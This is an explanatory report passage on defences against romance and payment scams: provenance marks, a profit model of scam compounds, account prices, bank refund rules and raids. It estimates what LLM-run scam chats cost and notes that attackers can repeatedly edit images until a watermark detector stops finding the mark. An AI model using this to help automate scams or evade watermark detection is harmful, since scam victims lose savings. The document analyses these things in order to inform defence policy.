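### Why a missing label says little about a scam

A missing provenance label, like a missing optional identity badge, is useful evidence only if honest content normally has a label. If 1 percent of pictures from strangers are part of a scam and only 2 percent of the honest ones have a camera signature, an unsigned picture has at most a 1.02 percent chance of being part of a scam. Even if nearly all honest pictures were signed, a scammer could use a genuine, signed photograph of a stranger.

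Laws that require AI marks cannot close this gap, because scammers can choose tools that don't add them. The AI Act's marking duty covers complete systems, including open-source ones, but not the models inside them. A scam compound that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would therefore be responsible for marking the output itself. Like account bans, strict marking by OpenAI and Google could push scammers toward such models, and most marked pictures would then come from honest people.

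In an encrypted chat, only the recipient's app could check a picture and display a label, and checking for watermarks this way would require a detector on every phone. Young and colleagues warn that public access to a detector helps attackers, who can keep editing an image until the detector no longer finds the mark.

Alternatively, recipients can check a picture themselves by uploading it to Google's Gemini app, which looks for Google's watermark, or to OpenAI's website, which looks for marks from OpenAI's tools. A negative result from either doesn't rule out other companies' generators. Recipients must also be suspicious enough to check, which Martin is not after six weeks of talking to Lin.

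### Where provenance helps most

A missing mark is strong evidence of fraud when the genuine sender almost always uses one. Suppose 1 percent of texts claiming to come from a bank are fake, 99.9 percent of the genuine ones appear under the bank's registered name, and scammers cannot use that name. A text without the name is then fake about 91 percent of the time. The bank can achieve this alone, whereas a missing signature on a holiday photograph becomes informative only after most of the world's cameras and apps have adopted signatures.

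Institutions can make it easier for the public to check who is contacting them. Since July 2024, nearly all Singaporean government agencies have sent their texts under the single name "gov.sg", so people no longer have to know which sender names are genuine. In 2023, the British bank Monzo added a screen to its app that shows whether the bank is currently calling the customer. The screen works even if a scammer has cloned an employee's voice and faked the bank's number, because it does not depend on the call.

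Signed media could do the same for public figures. Young and colleagues expect attention to shift from marking synthetic content to certifying authentic content, which they consider a priority. If a prime minister's office signed every video it published, platforms could hold any unsigned advertisement showing the prime minister until someone reviewed it. They would have to allow for news clips and satire, which often use footage without its original signature.

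Even a reliable mark protects people only in the channel where they expect it. Government impersonation cases in Singapore more than doubled in 2025, although "gov.sg" was already well established, because scammers could still call people by phone or on WhatsApp. An agency can reduce this risk by promising never to ask for money by phone, but victims have to remember the promise while a supposed police officer is threatening them with arrest.

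Provenance helps least against invented people, because there is no genuine Lin whose signature Martin could look for.

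## Economic deterrence: cost models, liability and sanctions

Scamming is a business, so a defence can work without exposing a single lie if it makes the business unprofitable. A simple model helps to compare defences of this kind:

profit per contact = r × (s × L × (1 − k) − c) − a

Contacting one person costs the scammer *a*, and a share *r* of the people contacted reply. Chatting with each person who replies, until they pay or drop out, costs *c* on average. A share *s* of those who reply eventually pay, and each loses *L*. Seizures and launderers' fees take a share *k* of the proceeds.

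In an example with invented numbers, each contact costs scammers $0.02, 1 percent of the people contacted reply, and 2 percent of those who reply lose $5,000 each. Each reply brings in $100 on average, of which the scammers keep $80. If working a reply costs $50, they make $30 per reply, or $0.28 per contact after paying for the contact itself. If an LLM cuts the cost of working a reply to $5, the profit per contact rises to $0.73.

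Cheap conversation also makes the business harder to ruin. Each row below changes one number, leaves the others alone and gives the value at which profit disappears:

| What a defence changes | Starting value | No profit if a reply costs $50 | No profit if a reply costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a contact (a) | $0.02 | $0.30 | $0.75 |
| Share of people who reply (r) | 1% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Share of repliers who pay (s) | 2% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
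| Share of proceeds lost (k) | 20% | 48% | 93% |

Police and banks might conceivably take half of a scam operation's proceeds. They are very unlikely to take 93 percent.

The model leaves out rent, bribes and other fixed costs. It also treats the number of contacts as unlimited, although a compound with 260 chat workers runs out of working hours long before it runs out of phone numbers. An LLM may help such an operation more by allowing more conversations than by making each one cheaper.

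### What an LLM conversation costs

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for an API. The design of the researchers' chat agent allows a rough check. For every reply, the agent reread its instructions, a summary of each earlier day and the recent messages. If this averages 6,000 tokens per reply over a two-month chat, with 40 messages a day, 20 of them from the LLM, the model reads 120,000 tokens a day and writes about 600.

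Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote most of the agent's messages, had a 2025 list price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The chat would therefore cost about $0.37 a day, nearly all of it for rereading. The agent also used an LLM to write its summaries and decide when to get in touch, so the true cost might be twice that, or $0.74 a day.

Most people who reply drop out early. If 70 of every 100 stop after two days, 20 after two weeks and 10 after two months, the average chat lasts about ten days. Handling each reply then costs between $4 and $8, close to the lower figure in the model.

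A worker who keeps 30 conversations going costs less than this LLM only if the compound spends under $11 to $22 a day on him, including food, guards and whatever it paid the trafficker. The insiders' claim was therefore plausible for a leading commercial model at 2025 prices. It fails for a model that costs a tenth as much, because $1 or $2 a day would barely feed the worker. The small LLM bill of Chatterbox, the decoy-victim system, also suggests that an LLM can cost less than a worker.

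The model's higher figure, $50 per reply, corresponds to a worker who costs about $150 a day. An LLM therefore saves a gang a lot of money if it pays wages, but little if it uses forced labour. Gressel and colleagues list other reasons for a compound to automate: LLMs can hold more conversations at once in more languages, may win more trust, and need no building that police can raid.

### Why scammers look for gullible people

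Many fraudulent emails about stolen riches openly claim to come from Nigeria, although Nigerian scams are widely known. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) explains this by comparing the scammer to a detection system. The scammer's false positives are people who take up his time and never pay. *Why Nigeria?* (2012), StatsChat's summary of the argument, describes dealing with people who answer the first email as the operation's largest cost. An absurd opening puts off nearly everyone who would have seen through the scam later, so the scammer spends his time on the few who remain.

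The model reproduces the argument. Suppose a scammer sends a million messages, and each victim who pays is worth $4,000 after laundering:

| Opening message | People who reply | People who pay | Profit if a reply costs $50 | Profit if a reply costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10,000 | 100 | −$120,000 | $330,000 |
| Far-fetched | 1,000 | 50 | $130,000 | $175,000 |

When conversation is expensive, scammers earn more from a far-fetched message than a plausible one, even though it finds half as many victims. The plausible message becomes more profitable once conversation is cheap, so LLMs should lead scammers to filter less and pursue people they used to drop as too sceptical or too poor. If a successful scam brings in $4,000, a reply that costs $50 to work is worth pursuing only if the person has at least a 1.25 percent chance of paying. At $5, the threshold falls to 0.125 percent.

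Herley derived his result from a model of attackers in general, not from scammers' accounts, and romance baiting complicates it. Scam compounds hand their best targets to senior staff for the extraction stage, and senior staff are still scarce. When chat is cheap, a scammer has no reason to filter at first contact but would still filter before the handover.

Defences that waste scammers' time also work less well when conversations are cheap to run. Suppose decoys answer as many messages as real people do, which doubles the reply rate and halves the share of repliers who pay. If each reply costs the scammer $50 to handle, profit per contact falls from $0.28 to a loss of $0.22. If each reply costs $5, profit falls only from $0.73 to $0.68.

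### The price of a fake account

Scammers need accounts before they can contact anyone, and most platforms ask for a phone number. Shops on the open internet rent out numbers for long enough to receive the confirmation code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks their prices. In a year of prices collected from four sellers, a typical code cost less than 30 cents, according to The Jerusalem Post. The index updates daily and covers more than 500 platforms, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

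Prices differ widely between platforms. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives averages of $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, but only $0.10 for Instagram and $0.08 for Facebook and the dating app Grindr. WhatsApp and Telegram can display the number to the other person, so a scammer who poses as a woman in Boston needs an American number. Facebook keeps the number hidden, so the scammer can use one from whichever country is cheapest.

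Prices for SMS verification codes also differ between countries. Codes cost nearly $5 for Japanese numbers and around $3 for Australian ones, where SIM cards are more expensive and the rules are stricter, according to Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts*. An American number for WhatsApp costs about $3.

The effect on a scammer depends on how many people each account reaches before the platform bans it. A $1.02 account that writes to 51 strangers costs 2 cents per contact, the model's figure. To remove all profit at $50 per reply, WhatsApp would have to ban that account after about three strangers. A $3 account would have to reach ten strangers to break even, or only four if the scammer's conversations are cheap. Regulators who raise SIM card prices and platforms that ban faster therefore reinforce each other.

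An identity check raises the price far more. If the identity documents behind a profile cost $85, the account would have to reach 283 strangers to break even at $50 per reply, or 113 at $5. The same reasoning supports mandatory advertiser verification, and Meta's surcharge on suspicious advertisers also raises the cost of a contact.

These prices cover only the phone check. Scammers may also pay for network connections that hide their location and for accounts with some history. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account shops by the security company DomainTools, found a seller offering Google advertising accounts from agencies for £5 to €300 and promising that Google trusts them more. A listing does not prove that the account works or that the seller delivers it.

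### Making banks pay: the British experiment

Liability laws target those who could stop a scam but do not bear the loss. The threshold formula for advertisers, *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*), also applies to a bank deciding whether to hold a payment. Suppose holding an honest payment costs the bank $20 in staff time and customer annoyance, and a scam costs it $50 in complaint handling. The bank will hold a payment only if the probability of fraud exceeds 29 percent. If it must also repay half of a $5,000 loss, the threshold falls to 0.8 percent.

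Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund customers whom scammers tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. Before then, the recipient's bank usually owed nothing. Banks can refuse a customer who was careless, unless the customer was vulnerable, and can deduct up to £100 from a refund.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, drew on data from 23 payment firms, a survey, and interviews with 25 firms and other organisations. It found that losses to scams over Britain's main instant payment system were about 21 percent lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million of payments fell from £181 to £116.

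This seems to contradict UK Finance, which reported a 19 percent rise in authorised losses in 2025. But UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counted it on the day it happened. One claims firm found that its clients took up to 18 months on average to report an investment scam. Many of the claims banks closed in 2025 therefore concerned payments made before the rule.

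For the same reason, the evaluation provides little evidence about romance baiting. Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months so that it could compare the periods fairly, and it warns that it cannot yet assess investment scams. If Martin made his last deposit in the summer of 2025 and complained a year later, the figures exclude his loss.

All firms came under the rule on the same day, so there was no untreated group for comparison. The case that the rule reduced losses rests partly on which firms' losses fell. Frontier Economics found that the five firms with the highest share of scams among incoming payments in 2023 cut that share by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23 percent. This is consistent with the rule having an effect, because it cost the first group the most. Some of the difference would probably have appeared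 anyway, since a firm with an unusually bad year tends to do better the next year, and new firms improve their controls as they grow.

The interviews also suggest that the rule contributed to the fall. One firm that had not previously refunded victims called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" and said its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that already refunded victims under a voluntary code more often said the rule had sped up existing plans. Overall, the rule very likely caused part of the fall, which is all the evaluation claims. The regulator's announcement, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, goes further and says the fall was "due to the policy".

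A 21 percent fall in revenue would hurt an expensive scam operation much more than a cheap one. In the invented example, it would cut profit per contact by 60 percent if a reply costs $50, but by only 23 percent if a reply costs $5.

#### Where the British rule does not reach

The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or transfers between a customer's own accounts. A victim of romance baiting often sends money to an exchange account in their own name, buys cryptocurrency and sends it to the scammers, so under the rule the victim generally bears the loss.

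Scam payments to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, though that growth began in the spring of 2023, well before the rule. Most of Frontier Economics' interviewees thought that scammers were changing their methods and that some of the fraud had moved.

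Whether the policy pays for itself depends on displacement. Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year more on prevention and administration, so a £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million to the benefit for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracted the whole £39 million increase in foreign payments, which gives a range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The consultancy still expects a net benefit because it thinks fraud would have grown without the rule, partly through AI. Such growth is likely, but nobody has measured it.

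The calculation does not include the value of avoiding distress. Frontier Economics estimates that there were 34,800 fewer scam cases a year, and 85 percent of victims in a survey described long-term effects. A policy that only broke even financially would still be worth having if most of the people spared in those cases avoided scams altogether, but much less so if the scammers found victims elsewhere.

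Victims recovered 65 percent of all losses to these scams, up from 54 percent. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure of 88 percent, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026 because it counts only losses that the rule covers. Of about 438,300 claims in that period, the rule covered 301,500.

### Careless customers, blocked payments and higher prices

The British figures so far give little support to opponents of refunds, who argue that people will take less care if a bank covers their losses, or will invent scams to get money. Banks rejected about 3 percent of claims because the customer had been careless, and claims they could show to be false made up 0.5 percent of the total by value.

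Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because banks say that carelessness is hard to prove and some suspect more false claims than they can show. A January 2025 survey provides better evidence, since only 24 percent of consumers knew that the rule existed, and people cannot take risks because of a refund they have never heard of. This argument will weaken as the rule becomes better known, and scammers can speed that up by assuring nervous victims that the bank will refund any loss.

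Over-blocking is a more serious problem, because liability leads banks to set a low threshold for stopping payments, which also catches honest ones. Banks in Singapore must block payments that rapidly drain a large balance or hold them for at least 24 hours. The Monetary Authority of Singapore acknowledges in its *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) that a substantial number of the payments banks flag are legitimate, and that the hold has caused inconvenience. The British evaluation found more friction for cryptocurrency and foreign payments but no fall in overall use of instant payments.

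Banks can also avoid liability by refusing whole groups of customers. The Digital Economy Council of Australia's *DECA SPF Submission* (2026) warns that Australia's planned duties on banks would entrench "debanking", in which banks close the accounts of cryptocurrency businesses. The council represents those businesses and so has an interest in the claim, but banks do have this incentive. Frontier Economics also recorded fears that firms would stop serving higher-risk customers, but found no clear evidence of this in the first year.

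Britain's refund rule did not change the total refund bill, because less fraud offset higher refund rates. It added £44 million to £56 million in other costs, such as fraud teams, or about £1 a year for each adult if banks pass all of it on. The burden falls unevenly across firms. Refund costs at one firm rose by 2.6 percent of its revenue, and smaller payment companies said the costs were harder for them to absorb. If the rule drives such firms out of the market, customers will also lose from reduced competition, which a one-year study is too short to detect.

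### Sharing the bill with platforms and phone companies

According to a 2024 analysis by the British regulator, scams that started on online platforms accounted for 69 percent of cases and 30 percent of losses, and those that started with calls or texts for another 31 percent of losses. The British rule charges none of this to platforms or phone companies. Other governments spread the bill more widely, although most of their rules are too new or too narrow to have a measurable effect:

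| Place | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The bank if it failed in a duty, otherwise the phone company if it did, otherwise the victim | In force since December 2024, for phishing only |
| Australia | Banks, phone companies and platforms that broke their duties, in equal shares | Most duties start on 31 March 2027 |
| European Union | Banks in certain cases, which can then reclaim the money from platforms that ignored a report | A parliamentary committee approved the agreed text in May 2026 |

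Singapore's order of payment comes from a guide by IMDA, the telecoms regulator. Goh and Tok explain in *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* that it applies to phishing scams in which the scammer impersonates a legitimate organisation. According to the Monetary Authority of Singapore, victims made the transfer themselves in 79 percent of scam cases in the first half of 2025, so the framework does not cover most cases.

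Singapore's scam cases fell by 14.4 percent in the first half of 2026, and cases with losses of S$100,000 or more fell by 24.5 percent. The Singapore Police Force credits other measures, and the framework is unlikely to have caused much of the decline because it covers only a minority of cases.

#### Australia

Australia has the broadest scheme. Its Scams Prevention Framework has covered banks, phone companies and digital platforms since 23 May 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). Companies had until 1 September to join a common complaints service, and most of their duties to prevent, detect and disrupt scams begin in March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. The first rules, the *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026*, are in force. A breach can cost a company up to A$50 million, and victims can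 sue, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

The Australian Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) proposes that companies automatically refund verified losses below A$3,000, because investigating them could cost more than the loss. Most complaints fall below that limit, but they account for a small fraction of the money lost. For losses above it, only companies that broke their duties would pay, normally in equal shares. They could not reduce their share by blaming a business outside the framework, such as a cryptocurrency exchange.

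That last provision would help victims of romance baiting, whose money usually passes through an exchange. Otherwise, the scheme may help them less than the British one helps victims of ordinary bank transfer scams. A British bank must refund most of these customers even if it did everything right, so it benefits from any method that stops scams, including those regulators haven't thought of. An Australian bank avoids liability by meeting its code and has less reason to go further, so the code will have to change about as fast as the scams do.

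Splitting liability equally also weakens the incentive to prevent scams. If a platform, a phone company and a bank all broke their duties in a A$90,000 scam, each pays A$30,000. A platform that could prevent the scam for A$40,000 would rather pay its share, even though spending the A$40,000 would avoid the whole A$90,000 loss.

The A$3,000 limit has drawn opposite complaints. According to Martin's *Australia's scam crackdown just got mandatory*, banks want to pay only when they have broken the code, and fear that criminals will exploit automatic refunds. A gang could file many invented claims, each too small to justify an investigation. National Seniors Australia objects that the limit is far below Britain's £85,000. Both complaints have some merit, since a low limit does little for someone who has lost their savings, and a high one would attract more false claims. Consumer Action, an advocacy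 group, blames the slow start for losses in the meantime, and cites official data showing that reported scam losses had risen by 16 percent in 2026. That figure predates the main duties, so it can form part of a baseline but can't show whether the duties work.

#### Europe and the United States

The European Parliament and EU governments agreed on a payments reform in November 2025. According to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough*, a platform will be liable to a bank that has refunded a defrauded customer if someone told the platform about the fraudulent content and it failed to remove it.

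Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the economic affairs committee approved the agreement by 50 votes to 2. The rules should apply about 21 months after publication, according to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026), which means 2028 at the earliest.

Meta rejected or ignored most of the reports in the consumer groups' test. Under the new rules, each such report of a real scam could expose it to a claim from a bank. The condition has two gaps. A platform owes nothing for a scam that nobody has reported, so it is not liable for the losses of an advertisement's first victims. It also owes nothing unless a bank has first paid a refund. A friendly message from Lin would hardly count as fraudulent content, even if Martin's daughter reported it.

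American federal law requires banks to refund transfers that a customer did not authorise, but generally not those that a scammer persuaded the customer to make. The SCAM Act, a Senate bill, would keep that rule and require online platforms to verify their advertisers. In the model, this would raise the cost of each contact without changing the proceeds. Taiwan's experience with the same kind of verification rule suggests that it would reduce scam advertising somewhat and move some of it elsewhere.

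### Seizures, sanctions and raids

Governments also attack scam operations directly. Seizures take the proceeds, sanctions on launderers raise the fees they charge, and raids make workers and buildings more expensive.

The largest seizure came in October 2025, when American prosecutors filed to forfeit about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion. They accused Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, of running scam compounds with forced labour. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the group the same day. In April 2025 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that the region's scam centres made just under $40 billion a year in profit. The seizure equals only about four and a half months of those profits, and part of its value came from a rise in the price of bitcoin.

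Seizures deter bosses only if they expect to lose more than they can earn. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05 percent of the perpetrators of romance-baiting scams are ever caught. If a boss regards arrest as a $10 million loss, a 0.05 percent risk of arrest is an expected loss of $5,000, which is trivial compared with a compound's income. The risk may be much higher for someone as prominent as Chen. Most people police find in raids are trafficked workers who never chose the business, and no penalty could deter them. Gressel and colleagues recommend immunity for these workers and investigations that reach beyond low-level recruiters.

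Sanctions on launderers have pushed business from one marketplace to another. Huione, a Cambodian financial group, ran a market on Telegram where vendors sold money-laundering services and stolen data to scammers. In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to cut the group off from American banks, and Telegram closed the market's channels. The blockchain analysis company Elliptic then found that many vendors had moved to Tudou Guarantee, another Telegram market, in which Huione owned a stake. The vendors must have lost customers and time, but the trade continued.

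Scam compounds have recovered from crackdowns. In February 2025, after Thailand cut off electricity and fuel, armed groups around the Myanmar town of Myawaddy released about 7,000 people from compounds. That October, AFP published satellite images showing new construction at compounds in the area. The same month, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best known compounds, and reported finding more than 2,000 people there. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime had already described scam groups spreading to Africa, South Asia and the Pacific as pressure in Southeast Asia grew.

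These cases are good evidence that operations move, but they do not show how much of the business survives each move. Reported losses do not show this either, since they rose in the United States and fell in Singapore during the same year. Platforms could measure the effect better than police can. After a raid, Meta could check whether the accounts it links to that compound went silent, how many new accounts appeared with the same devices or scripts, and which country they came from.

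Raids may also speed up automation. Suppose a compound spends $10 a day on a worker who keeps 30 conversations going, slightly less than the LLM would cost in the earlier estimate. If raids force the compound to move twice a year, bribe new officials and pay traffickers more, the worker may cost $25 a day, and the LLM becomes cheaper. Gressel and colleagues expect scammers to switch to LLMs as police pressure grows. Fewer people would then suffer in compounds, which is a good reason for raids in itself, but the scams would run from rented servers and a few apartments, where police would have much less to find.
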